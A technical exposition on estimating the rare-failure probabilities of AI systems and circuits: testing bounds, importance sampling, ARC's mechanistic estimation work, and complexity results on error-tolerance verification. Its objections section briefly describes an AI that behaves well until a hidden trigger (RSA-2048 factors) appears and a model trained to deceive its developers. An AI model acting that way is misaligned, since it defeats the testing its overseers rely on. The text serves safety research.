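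For the press controller with eight equally likely inputs, a tolerance of 0.1 requires 30 tests. The faulty press has an error rate of 1/8, so it passes all 30 with probability $(7/8)^{30}$, which is less than 2%. If a hand is present only one time in a hundred, the error rate drops to 1/400 and the same press passes 93% of the time. Passing it is acceptable because 1/400 is within the tolerance.

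Passing every test is evidence that the error rate is below epsilon, but it does not show that the rate is zero. A system with one unsafe input in $2^{100}$ will pass 3 billion tests practically every time, as a perfect system would.

The 5% is the chance that a bad system passes. The share of passing systems that are bad can be higher. Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidate systems have an error rate of exactly epsilon and the other 100 are perfect. About 45 of the bad systems pass, along with all 100 perfect ones, so about 31% of the systems that pass are bad.

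Repeated attempts also raise the risk of passing a bad system. A team that patches its system after every failure and tests again has a new 5% chance of passing a bad version each time. If 20 versions in a row are bad, the chance that at least one passes can reach 64%. To prevent this, the team can draw new inputs for each version and divide $\delta$ by the number of versions planned. For 20 versions, this only doubles the length of a run, to $6/\epsilon$, because the length depends on the logarithm of $\delta$.

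### Systems that fail now and then

This test can reject systems whose error rate is above zero but within the tolerance. A system with an error rate of half the tolerance, for example, has only a 22% chance of passing 3/epsilon tests without a failure. The test is designed to distinguish an error rate of 0 from one of at least epsilon. A requirement that tolerates some failures needs a test with a different gap, such as one that distinguishes an error rate of at most epsilon from one of at least 2 epsilon.

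For this question, the tester runs all $N$ tests, counts the unsafe inputs, and accepts if the count $X$ is below $1.5\,\varepsilon N$. The Chernoff bound limits how often such a count strays far from its average $\mu$. For any fraction $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr[X \ge (1+t)\mu] \le e^{-t^2\mu/3}, \qquad \Pr[X \le (1-t)\mu] \le e^{-t^2\mu/2}.$$

If the error rate is epsilon, the average count is $\varepsilon N$, and a wrong rejection requires a count at least 50% above it. The first bound, with $t = 1/2$, makes the probability of this at most $e^{-\varepsilon N/12}$. If the error rate is 2 epsilon, the average is $2\varepsilon N$, and a wrong acceptance requires a count at least 25% below it, which has probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon N/16}$. Error rates further from the gap make both mistakes less likely. So

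$$N = \frac{16\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

tests keep both risks below $\delta$. At 95% confidence that is 48/epsilon, or 48 billion tests for a tolerance of $10^{-9}$. The Chernoff bound is generous, though, and a direct calculation with the Poisson distribution shows that 20/epsilon tests are enough.

The gap question is in the promise version of BPP when epsilon is at least $1/n^k$ for some fixed $k$. Random testing then needs at most a constant times $n^k$ runs of the circuit, each taking polynomial time, and its risk of error is well below the 1/3 that BPP allows. If epsilon is near $1/2^n$, the number of tests is near $2^n$, and random testing is no better than trying every input.

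A narrower gap requires many more tests. Telling an error rate of $\varepsilon$ from one of $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$ takes roughly $11/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ tests when $\gamma$ is small. For a tolerance of one in a million and a gap of 1%, that is about 110 billion tests. If the gap shrinks to a single input out of $2^n$ and the tolerance is a constant such as 1/2, random testing takes on the order of $4^n$ tests, far more than the $2^n$ needed to test every input.

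### Why a black-box tester needs about 1/epsilon tests

Choosing tests more cleverly can't help much if the tester sees only outputs. To prove this, take a perfect system with $2^n$ equally likely inputs, and make a faulty version that fails only on a random set of $\varepsilon 2^n$ inputs.

Suppose a tester runs at most $q$ tests and may choose each one after seeing the earlier results. As long as every result is "safe", the tester chooses the same next test on the faulty system as it would on the perfect one. It can therefore detect a difference only if at least one of the $q$ inputs it would try on the perfect system lies in the unsafe set. Each of these inputs is in the unsafe set with probability $\varepsilon$, so the probability that at least one of them is in it is at most $q\varepsilon$.

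If the tester rejects the perfect system with probability at most $\delta$, it rejects the faulty one with probability at most $\delta + q\varepsilon$. A reliable tester must reject the faulty one with probability at least $1-\delta$. Hence

$$q \ge \frac{1-2\delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

At 95% confidence and a tolerance of $10^{-9}$, that is 900 million tests. The proof also covers testers that make random choices.

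If the tester must never reject a perfect system, the bound is higher. Such a tester can reject only after a test fails. When $q$ is small compared with $2^n$, $q$ different inputs all miss the random unsafe set with probability close to $(1-\varepsilon)^q$. Reducing this probability to $\delta$ takes almost exactly the $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ tests in the table, so the simple algorithm is about as good as any black-box test of this kind can be.

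Without random choices, a tester must try more than a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of all inputs before accepting, because the system could fail on every untested input.

The argument relies on the assumption that the unsafe set could be anywhere, so a tester who knows where failures are more common, for example from reading the code, may need fewer tests.

### Sampling where failures are likely

Importance sampling is one way to use such knowledge. The tester draws inputs from a new distribution $q(x)$ that makes suspicious inputs more likely, and corrects for this by giving each unsafe input the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is its original probability. The average weight, counting safe inputs as 0, is an unbiased estimate of the error rate.

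In the press example with a hand present one time in a hundred, a tester who suspects the hand sensor can put a hand under the press in half the tests. The unsafe input (1,1,1) then comes up in one test in eight instead of one in 400. Each occurrence is weighted by 0.01/0.5 = 1/50, so the estimate averages 1/8 × 1/50 = 1/400, the correct error rate. This method needs 1/57 as many tests as plain sampling for the same accuracy.

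Importance sampling helps only if the tester is right about where the system is likely to fail. If the new distribution rarely draws the inputs on which the system fails, most runs will include no failures and give an estimate of 0. The estimate is still unbiased, because the few runs that do include one give far too high a number, but this doesn't help someone who does only one run. Seeing no failures with importance sampling therefore doesn't give the same guarantee as seeing none with plain sampling.

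Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. It needs a score that rises as the system gets closer to failing, such as a classifier's confidence in the wrong answer. The tester might draw 1,000 inputs, keep the 100 with the highest scores, and copy each ten times. The tester then moves every copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the lowest score among the 100 inputs kept. The copies spread out until they are typical of the top tenth of all inputs, and the tester keeps the highest-scoring tenth of these in the next round. If the inputs reach the failure region after nine rounds, the estimated error rate is $10^{-9}$. With 20 steps per copy, this takes fewer than 200,000 runs instead of billions. Stefan Webb and colleagues proposed a version of the method for image classifiers in 2019.

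Splitting doesn't work when nothing leads up to the failure. If a system misbehaves only on one 100-bit password and treats all other inputs alike, those inputs all get the same score, so the score can't guide the random steps toward the password.

### Extrapolating from the activations

Methods that search for unsafe inputs can't estimate an error rate if the search is too hard. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives an extreme case. Suppose a model outputs a 256-bit scrambled summary of its input, called the SHA-256 hash. Nobody can find an input that produces a particular hash, but we can easily estimate that hash's probability as $1/2^{256}$ by treating the output as random.

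The experiment compared searching with extrapolation on three small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with one, two and four layers. A language model gives a score to every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, and in this experiment it always output the token with the highest score. The model "failed" when it output one particular token out of 48,262.

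The inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or "He screamed:" followed by random capital letters. Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4 billion times per distribution to find the true probabilities. They then picked up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs. With plain sampling, the target token almost never appears in that many runs, so the estimate is usually 0.

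Two of the methods used importance sampling. Both looked for inputs that favour the target by using gradients, which measure how a small change to the input affects the target's score. The simpler method changed the probability of each input token independently. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could also find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

The other two methods extrapolated from the model's activations, which are its internal numbers. One, a baseline, fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and used it to estimate the probability that the target scores highest. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, split the last layer's activations into two uncorrelated parts and combined the first part from every run with the second part from every other run. With 65,000 runs, this gives about 4 billion artificial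 samples, and sorting makes it possible to count the ones that produce the target without checking each one. This method assumes that the two parts are independent.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. A perfect estimate has a loss of 0, and an estimate has a loss of 1.5 if it is about 4 times too low or 11 times too high. These are the averages over the eight distributions:

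| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling beat extrapolation on all three models, and both beat the constant guess, a proxy for plain sampling. Quadratic logit decomposition, an extrapolation method, improved with more runs but levelled off before it matched importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that its independence assumption was the cause.

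The scores somewhat overstate how well all the methods work, because before scoring, Wu and Hilton corrected each method's estimates with a curve fitted to other targets whose true probabilities they knew. Someone looking for an unknown rare failure would not have such targets. The models were also tiny, and a single unwanted token is easy to block with a filter.

### The matching sampling principle

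Both researchers did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. A year later, in *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) wrote that black-box methods were still ahead, counting importance sampling among them. Meanwhile, ARC had turned to simpler systems and a more basic goal.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls that goal the matching sampling principle. The principle is a conjecture that an algorithm can estimate whatever random sampling can, at least as well, by reasoning from the structure of the system. Under this conjecture, every type of network has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation, which may be about as long as the weights themselves. Given the explanation and a budget of $N$ runs, the estimator must take at most a constant times as long as $N$ runs of the network, and its mean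 squared error must be no larger than that of an average over $N$ random samples.

If the estimator had to estimate only one average, the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC therefore requires it to estimate many related averages, each taken by fixing part of the input at random and averaging over the rest. The error only has to be small on average across these estimates.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but it roughly means that the estimator may never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried, and the only other information is a rough argument that the average output is 0. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would estimate it as $100/2^n$, because it cannot assume that the 100 results apply to any other input. If the network does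 always output 1, the explanation must include the reason.

ARC illustrates the possible gain over random testing with a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with probability one in a million. The catastrophe has probability $10^{-18}$, so seeing it in random tests takes about $10^{18}$ samples. If the three conditions are known, an estimator can measure the probability of each one separately and multiply the results, which takes about 3 million samples.

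Three million samples is the minimum, since it gives about one hit per condition. An estimate within about 10% requires about 300 hits per condition, which takes 300 million samples for each condition. Sampling the catastrophe directly to the same accuracy would take $10^{20}$ samples.

The estimate assumes that the conditions are independent, which the samples can't show. Suppose that when the first condition holds, the second holds one time in a thousand, and when both hold, the third holds one time in a thousand. The catastrophe then has probability $10^{-12}$, a million times the estimate. But the first two conditions occur together only once in a billion inputs, so 3 million samples would almost certainly include no such input, and the dependence would go undetected. Only an argument about the system and its inputs can justify multiplying the three probabilities.

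The principle alone also guarantees nothing about rare failures. For a failure with probability $p$, an average over $N$ samples has a mean squared error of $p(1-p)/N$. An estimator that always answers 0 has a squared error of $p^2$, which is smaller whenever $p$ is below $1/(N+1)$. So an estimator can match sampling on all failures this rare by answering 0 every time. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling everywhere will do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit.

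An explanation might exist without anyone being able to find it. Most cryptographers think it is possible to scramble a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its input-output behaviour, and someone could do the same to a network's weights. ARC proposes building the explanation during training, as the network's structure forms, and conjectures that this need not take much longer than training itself.

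### Results on random networks

ARC first published a large gain over sampling in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The task was to estimate a given network's average output without running the network. The networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit in a layer feeds into every unit in the next. Their weights were random, as they are before training, and their inputs were drawn from a normal distribution.

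The method, cumulant propagation, tracks the distribution of the activations through the network one layer at a time. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, which are the averages, the variances and covariances, and higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants in a simple way. To handle the nonlinear units, the method replaces their functions with polynomials. It keeps only cumulants up to some order $K$, and in a wide random network the ones it drops are small. With $n$ units per layer, the mean squared error shrinks like $1/n^K$.

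Wu and colleagues prove that when high accuracy is needed, this method reaches the same error as sampling in about $1/n$ of the time. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial units, but experiments with ReLU networks agree with the result. With 256 units per layer, their best versions needed around 1,000 times less computation than sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times less for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

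The advantage was greater for rare events. In one experiment, a "failure" occurred when the input to a final unit exceeded 3. The method estimated failure probabilities of around two in a million with an error of less than 30%, using as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Plain sampling would need over 6 million runs for the same accuracy. The method still outperformed all the tested alternatives at probabilities as low as about two in 100 million.

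These savings are in arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that on a real computer the algorithms often take longer than sampling, because ARC hasn't optimised the code. The more serious limitation is that the method is for networks with random weights. Training can make specific high-order cumulants important, and the method drops those.

Cumulant propagation also gives a weaker guarantee than random testing. It bounds the average error over randomly drawn networks, while the rule of three holds for every system, including one designed to pass the test. Certifying a particular network this way would require a separate argument that it resembles a random one.

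ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports similar results for counting problems. It describes algorithms that roughly match or beat sampling at estimating how many solutions a random 3-SAT formula has. For another counting problem, the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s, ARC's algorithm still does worse than sampling. These results are consistent with the hardness results for the zero-error question, because the formulas are random and an error comparable to that of sampling is too large to distinguish a formula with no solutions from a formula with one.

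ARC launched a public contest in 2026 to find methods that work for deeper networks. The contest allows any method, but ARC expects the best ones to avoid sampling entirely. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, entrant skye_nygaard (2026) instead ran every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs, and scored 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling benchmark on 50 public test networks.

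### Objections and replies

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, gives the most detailed criticism in *Low Probability Estimation*. He points out that the correlations that matter may be in the world and not in the model. Suppose a chatbot misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once. How often these traits occur together depends on the people who write prompts, and no analysis of the weights can reveal it.

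Matolcsi reports that ARC thinks an estimator needs only as much information about such correlations as the model itself has. He replies that in a year at ARC he couldn't work out what this means. He also expects that a model usually has no information about how often its own random misbehaviour will occur, so this standard wouldn't produce useful estimates of that frequency.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Mike Winer instead proposes learning the distribution of inputs from real samples and using mechanistic analysis only on the model. The model needs that analysis because training has optimised it to look good, possibly to the point of deceiving its developers, while nothing has optimised the world's data in this way. He says ARC has spent very little time on this part of the problem.

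A second objection is that some triggers practically never appear in a test distribution. Matolcsi discusses an example from ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, in which an AI system behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has been able to factor. Any distribution that people can write down today gives those factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would then be too close to zero to influence training.

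Hilton's partial reply is to define the distribution by a property of its inputs. An estimator might be able to reason about "inputs whose hash starts with a long string of zeros", even though nobody can produce one. The same approach could cover correct factorisations. But someone still has to think of the right property, and ARC has no algorithm that can handle such distributions for a trained network.

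Matolcsi's biggest doubt is whether the estimates can work at all for realistic systems. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A story can reach that sentence in countless ways, and he sees no feasible way to add up their probabilities. He also reads the 2024 experiments as a negative result for ARC, because the method based on ARC's ideas performed worse than importance sampling.

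Winer says this criticism came before most of ARC's current programme, including the work on random networks. That work addresses the complaint that ARC's methods had never beaten a serious baseline, but only for untrained networks. Winer concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial structured system, and writes that continued failure there would be "a huge red flag".

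## Why is "at most epsilon" harder than zero when no gap is allowed?

A tolerance above zero can allow a system a vast number of failures, but one failure over the limit means it doesn't pass. Finding one unsafe input is then not enough to reject the system, so the checker has to count the unsafe inputs. As far as anyone knows, counting them exactly is much harder than finding one.

### Using up the allowance

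Take a formula $\varphi$ with $n$ variables and $N$ solutions, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of at most 1/2. We can build a system with $n + 1$ uniform input bits whose tolerance allows

$$K = \lfloor \varepsilon \, 2^{n+1} \rfloor$$

unsafe inputs. The extra bit selects one of two behaviours:

- If it is 0, the system reads the other $n$ bits as a binary number and fails if the number is below $K$.
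- If it is 1, the system fails if the other $n$ bits satisfy $\varphi$.

The system has $K + N$ unsafe inputs, so its error rate is within the tolerance exactly when $\varphi$ has no solution. Anyone who can answer the threshold question at this tolerance can therefore answer the zero-error question. The same construction works for tolerances between 1/2 and 1, with more extra bits.

With the press formula and a tolerance of 1/8, there are 16 inputs and $K$ is 2. The system fails on two inputs by design and on a third because (1,1,1) satisfies the formula. Its error rate is therefore 3/16, which exceeds the tolerance. If the formula had no solution, the rate would be exactly 1/8 and the system would pass.

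With $n = 100$ variables and a tolerance of one in a billion, the system is built to fail on about $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ inputs, and one more failure would exceed the tolerance. The exact question is therefore hard at every tolerance. But a system within the tolerance and one above it may differ on only one input in $2^{n+1}$, so the proof doesn't apply when there is a wide gap between the error rates to accept and those to reject, a case that random tests can decide.

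### From one extra failure to an exact count

We can also use the same system to count solutions. If it fails by design on only $K - s$ inputs, $s$ more failures are allowed, so it passes exactly when $N$ is at most $s$. A binary search over $s$ then finds $N$ after at most $n + 1$ threshold questions. For the press formula, $N$ could be anything from 0 to 8. The answer is yes to "at most 4?", "at most 2?" and "at most 1?" but no to "at most 0?", so $N$ is 1.

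This needs an allowance of at least $2^n$, because $N$ could be that large. The smaller the tolerance, the more extra bits the system needs, so that the inputs that test $\varphi$ make up a small enough share of all inputs. For a tolerance of one in a billion, 30 extra bits are enough. Akmal and Williams (2021), in *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time*, credit the counting argument to Gill and Simon, who introduced the class PP in the 1970s.

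The threshold question is in PP and is also PP-hard. Every problem in PP amounts to deciding whether some randomised polynomial-time program outputs "yes" with probability above 1/2. We can write that program as a circuit whose inputs are the random bits, and call an input unsafe if the program outputs "yes" on it. The circuit's error rate is then the probability of a "yes", so the problem becomes whether this rate exceeds 1/2. Adding inputs that always fail or never fail moves the cut-off from 1/2 to other values. Tantau (2022) notes in *On the Satisfaction Probability of k-CNF Formulas* that any fixed cut-off between 0 and 1 gives a PP-complete problem for general formulas, whether the question uses "at least" or "more than".

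One unsafe input is enough to prove that a system's error rate is not zero. Proving in the same way that a system with 100 input bits exceeds a tolerance of one in a billion would require listing more than $10^{21}$ unsafe inputs. Some systems allow a shorter proof, for example when a simple rule describes a large block of unsafe inputs. But if every violation of the tolerance had a short, quickly checked proof, PP would be part of NP. Since PP contains coNP, every formula without a solution would then have a short proof that it has none, which most complexity theorists doubt.

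### Toda's theorem

Computing $p$ exactly means counting unsafe inputs. Baluta and colleagues proved that this is #P-hard for binarised networks, using a reduction that preserves the number of solutions. Wurm's ReLU network construction also preserves the number of solutions if inputs are restricted to 0s and 1s, so counting is #P-hard for ReLU networks too. Luca Marzari and colleagues proved in 2023 that counting the unsafe inputs of a deep neural network is #P-complete.

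With real inputs, the exact answer may be too long to write down. *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (Myrisiotis, 2026) considers the average squared error between two networks. For some networks with one real input and a description of length about $n \log n$, this average is a fraction whose denominator has on the order of $2^n$ bits.

The main evidence that the threshold question is harder than the zero-error question comes from Toda's theorem, published in 1991. The theorem is about the polynomial hierarchy, which has NP and coNP on its first level. The second level includes questions such as "is there a setting of the controller for which no input is unsafe?", and each further level adds another "for all" or "there is". Toda proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer any question in the hierarchy with a single call to a subroutine that counts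 solutions exactly. A fast way to compute $p$ would therefore make the entire hierarchy easy. If a fast solver for NP problems were enough to compute $p$ exactly, the hierarchy would collapse to its lowest levels.

The proof has two steps. The first builds on Valiant and Vazirani's random parity constraints, which often reduce a formula's solutions to exactly one. Because one is odd, an algorithm that only determines whether the number of solutions is odd could solve every problem in NP with the help of random choices. Toda extended this to every level of the hierarchy.

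The second step recovers many such odd-or-even answers from one count. It uses the polynomial

$$g(x) = 3x^4 + 4x^3.$$

If $x$ is a multiple of some number $M$, then $g(x)$ is a multiple of $M^2$. If $x$ is one less than a multiple of $M$, then $g(x)$ is one less than a multiple of $M^2$. For example, with $M = 2$, $g(2) = 80$ is a multiple of 4, and $g(1) = 7$ is one less than a multiple of 4. Applying $g$ repeatedly to the number of solutions therefore gives a multiple of a very large number if the count is even, and one less than a multiple of it if the count is odd. By adding up the results for all possible random choices, we can tell how many choices gave an odd count. A #P counter can compute this sum because the sum is itself a number of solutions.

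### Estimating the count

Random testing estimates $p$ to within a fixed margin, so it can't determine whether $p$ exceeds the tolerance when the two are very close. Estimating $p$ to within a multiplicative factor, even a factor of a billion, is NP-hard because such an estimate is 0 exactly when $p$ is 0. For binarised networks, Baluta and colleagues conclude from their reduction that no randomised polynomial-time method can achieve every desired relative accuracy unless NP equals RP.

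A randomised polynomial-time algorithm can estimate a formula's number of solutions, $N$, to any fixed relative accuracy if it has an NP oracle, a subroutine that decides whether a formula has a solution. This result is called Stockmeyer's theorem, after Larry Stockmeyer's work in the 1980s. The algorithm sorts the solutions into random groups, which is called hashing, and can use the same parity constraints to do so. Each of the $N$ solutions satisfies all $k$ constraints with probability $1/2^k$, and the algorithm uses the oracle to check whether any solution does.

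- If $N$ is at most $2^k/4$, the average number of survivors is at most 1/4, so the oracle says "yes" with probability at most 1/4.
- If $N$ is at least $4 \cdot 2^k$, the average is at least 4. By Chebyshev's inequality, the oracle says "no" with probability at most 1/4.

The algorithm tests each $k$ from 0 to $n + 2$ many times, with new constraints each time, and takes the majority answer. If $k^*$ is the largest $k$ whose majority answer is "yes", $N$ very probably lies between $2^{k^*}/4$ and $8 \cdot 2^{k^*}$. If the majority answer is "no" even for $k = 0$, $N$ is 0.

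The estimate $2^{k^*}$ is within a factor of 8 of the number of solutions, $N$. To improve it, the algorithm joins $t$ copies of the formula, each with its own variables. The combined formula has $N^t$ solutions, so estimating that number within a factor of 8 and taking the $t$-th root gives $N$ within a factor of $8^{1/t}$. With 22 copies, the error is less than 10%.

Suppose a system with 100 input bits has $2^{60}$ unsafe inputs, so $p$ is about one in a trillion. Random testing would need around a trillion runs to find one failure. Hashing estimates $p$ to within a factor of 8 with about 10,000 oracle queries. In practice, a SAT solver (a program that searches for solutions of formulas) replaces the oracle. The counting tools that Baluta and colleagues rely on use hashing to divide the solutions into small groups, list the solutions in one group with a SAT solver, and multiply that count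 by the number of groups.

With an oracle, then, we can tell an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ from one of at least $2\varepsilon$, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The same method doesn't efficiently solve the exact threshold question, because it needs at least about $2/\gamma$ copies of the formula to detect a relative difference of $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is $1/2^n$, it needs exponentially many copies.

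### The exception for short clauses

Counting the solutions of a 3-CNF formula, a list of clauses with at most three literals each, is #P-complete. Researchers long assumed that deciding whether at least half of all assignments satisfy such a formula was PP-complete, and Tantau notes that about 15 papers conjectured or claimed it was hard. But Akmal and Williams proved in 2021 that this decision problem can be solved in linear time.

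Their algorithm returns "yes" if some literal occurs in every clause, because that literal is true in half of all assignments, and all of those satisfy the formula. Otherwise, it collects three-literal clauses that share no variables until no more can be added. Each one independently rules out 1/8 of the assignments, so if there are six, at most $(7/8)^6$, or 45%, of assignments satisfy the formula, and the algorithm returns "no".

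If there are five or fewer, they contain at most 15 variables, and every other three-literal clause contains at least one of these variables. Once the algorithm fixes their values, no remaining clause has more than two literals. For each setting, it again collects clauses with no variables in common. If it ever finds 242 of them, the answer is "no". Apart from one easy case, the reason is that some literal $\ell$ then occurs in at least eight clauses that otherwise have no variables in common, while at least one other clause does not contain $\ell$. When $\ell$ is true, that other clause still rules out at least 1/8 of the assignments. When $\ell$ is false, the eight shortened clauses leave at most $(3/4)^8$, or about 10%. In total, the satisfying fraction is at most

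$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac78 + \tfrac12 \cdot \left(\tfrac34\right)^8 \approx 0.488.$$

If the algorithm never finds that many, it can fix these variables too. This leaves clauses with one literal each, whose solutions are easy to count exactly. The running time is linear, but the constant factor in this simple analysis is above $10^{118}$. Akmal and Williams say they made no effort to reduce it.

Tantau found a simpler explanation, which covers every fixed clause length and every cut-off. For formulas with a given maximum clause length, there is a gap just below any cut-off where the fraction of satisfying assignments never falls. With clauses of at most two literals, for example, the possible fractions above 1/2 are 1, 3/4, 5/8, 9/16, 17/32 and so on, approaching 1/2. The fraction can also be exactly 1/2, but the largest possible value below that is 15/32. Estimating the fraction to within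 1/64 is therefore enough to decide whether at least half of the assignments satisfy the formula, and this takes about 6,000 random assignments at 95% confidence.

There is no such gap above 1/2, so sampling can't answer "more than half?". This question is NP-complete for formulas with four literals per clause. To prove this, Akmal and Williams take any 3-CNF formula and add the same new variable $x$ to every clause. Every assignment with $x$ true satisfies the new formula, and these are exactly half of all assignments. Setting $x$ to false leaves the original formula, so more than half of the assignments work exactly when the original formula has a solution. This is the simplest form of the construction from the start of the section, with a single variable filling the allowance.

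| Literals per clause | At least half? | More than half? | At least half, with one extra clause of any length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Up to 3 | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Up to $k$, for any fixed $k$ of 4 or more | Polynomial time | NP-complete | PP-complete |
| No limit | PP-complete | PP-complete | PP-complete |

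For a safety check with a tolerance of 1/2, which column applies depends on whether the clauses describe the safe or the unsafe inputs. If they are rules that every safe input must satisfy, then $p$ is at most 1/2 exactly when at least half of the inputs satisfy them, and the check is easy for any fixed clause length. If they describe the unsafe inputs, the system violates the requirement when more than half of the inputs satisfy them, so the check is coNP-complete with four literals per clause.

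Other cut-offs can change the complexity of the "more than" problem. With four literals per clause, a cut-off of 63/128 makes the problem complete for NL, a class inside P. At 15/16 the problem is trivial, because a single clause with four literals rules out 1/16 of the assignments.

None of this makes general circuits easier to check. The usual translation of a circuit into short clauses preserves the number of solutions, but each variable it adds for a gate doubles the number of assignments. For example, the press has one unsafe input out of eight, while its six-variable formula has one solution out of 64. A cut-off of one half of the circuit's inputs therefore becomes an exponentially small fraction of the formula's assignments. Akmal and Williams cite a proof that comparing the number of solutions of a 3-CNF formula with a cut-off such as $2^{n/3}$, out of $2^n$ assignments, is PP-complete.

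### A majority theorem for narrow networks

In October 2026, Bournez and colleagues stated that it is PP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network with three units per hidden layer outputs 0 on more than half of the $2^n$ valid codes. Their proof relies on the old assumption that deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a 3-CNF formula is PP-complete. Akmal and Williams had shown that this problem is in P, so the proof doesn't establish that the network problem is hard.

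The network problem still belongs to PP, and counting the codes on which the output is 0 is still #P-complete, because the proof of #P-completeness relies only on the hardness of counting. The majority theorem can probably be repaired. The part of the network that evaluates a clause reads all $n$ digits in turn and records whether any literal is true, so it should work for clauses of any length. The proof would then be valid if it started from formulas with long clauses, for which the majority problem is PP-complete.

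### Gaps too small to help

A gap makes the threshold question easy only if it is wide enough. A gap of $2^{-1000}$ takes only about 1,000 binary digits to write down, so a problem statement of modest length can include one. If a system has $n$ uniform input bits, no error rate lies strictly between 1/2 and $1/2 + 2^{-n}$. Deciding whether the error rate $p$ is at most 1/2 or at least $1/2 + 2^{-n}$ is therefore the same as answering the threshold question, so it is PP-complete despite the gap.

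Myrisiotis gives a recent example in which the task is to build a network instead of checking one. Given a collection of numbers to use as weights and biases, a limit on the number of units, and a target network, the problem is to decide whether the numbers can be arranged into a network whose average squared error against the target is at most some threshold. In the version with a gap, either some arrangement meets the threshold or every arrangement misses it by at least $\delta$. The problem is complete for $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$, the class of problems that an NP algorithm can solve with the help of a PP oracle, even with only two units, one of which is the output. This holds for real inputs drawn uniformly from a cube or from a normal distribution.

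The proof allows $\delta$ to be exponentially small, in which case the gap doesn't remove the need to count. If $\delta$ were at least $1/n^c$ for a fixed $c$ and the squared error had a fixed upper limit, random testing could check any proposed arrangement.

For normally distributed inputs, the problem stays just as hard with a fixed gap of 1/4. Myrisiotis shows this by scaling up the numbers and the target, which makes the squared errors so large that a gap of 1/4 is tiny by comparison. This kind of scaling can't produce a hard threshold question with a fixed gap for error rates, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

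## Does the hardness reach tolerances such as one in a billion?

The hardness of the zero-error question extends to a nonzero tolerance only if the tolerance is below the system's smallest possible nonzero error. For a system with 100 uniform input bits, that error is about $10^{-30}$, far smaller than one in a billion. However, the question is also hard at larger tolerances if someone can choose inputs on which the system fails.

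### The "death valley" argument

Jasper Yao makes the strongest case for the opposite view in *The Alignment Trap*. One theorem states that for a system able to evaluate formulas with $m$ variables, verifying safety is coNP-complete at any tolerance below $2^{-m}$. Another states that the problem stays coNP-complete at any tolerance below the smallest nonzero error. Both proofs translate a formula into a system in the usual way, so the system's error rate is either 0 or at least $2^{-m}$. A tolerance of $2^{-(m+1)}$ falls between these values, so the system is within the tolerance exactly when the formula is always true.

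Yao then applies the result to engineering, writing that a tolerance such as $10^{-9}$, as required in aviation or medicine, "falls squarely within this intractable region for any sufficiently complex system". According to Yao, a checker can verify tolerances only down to around 0.01, while practice requires less than $10^{-6}$. Yao calls the range between them the "death valley" of safety requirements.

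Rising capability is supposed to make this worse by shrinking the required tolerance towards zero, because society accepts a smaller probability of catastrophe from a system that can do more damage. Yao proves this limit by contradiction. If the tolerance never fell below some fixed value, it would carry a fixed risk, which would eventually exceed the acceptable risk. The number of decisions also matters, since a system that makes 1,000 decisions per second with an error rate of one in a billion would fail every 11.6 days on average.

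The second version of the paper makes the claim more prominent. Its abstract says that verification is coNP-complete "even for non-zero error tolerances". It no longer says that verification requires exponential time, which would have been harder to defend after Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT. Yao also presents the complexity results as one of five "pillars" of a broader thesis that AI alignment rests on a logical contradiction.

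### At most 29 variables

Yao's theorems require a tolerance below $2^{-m}$, a condition that gets stricter as the system grows. A tolerance of $10^{-9}$ meets it only if $m$ is at most 29, because $2^{29}$ is about 537 million and $2^{30}$ is more than a billion. Checking whether a formula with 29 variables is always true takes at most 537 million evaluations, or about nine minutes at a million evaluations per second. At a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ the limit is 19 variables, and at 0.01 it is 6.

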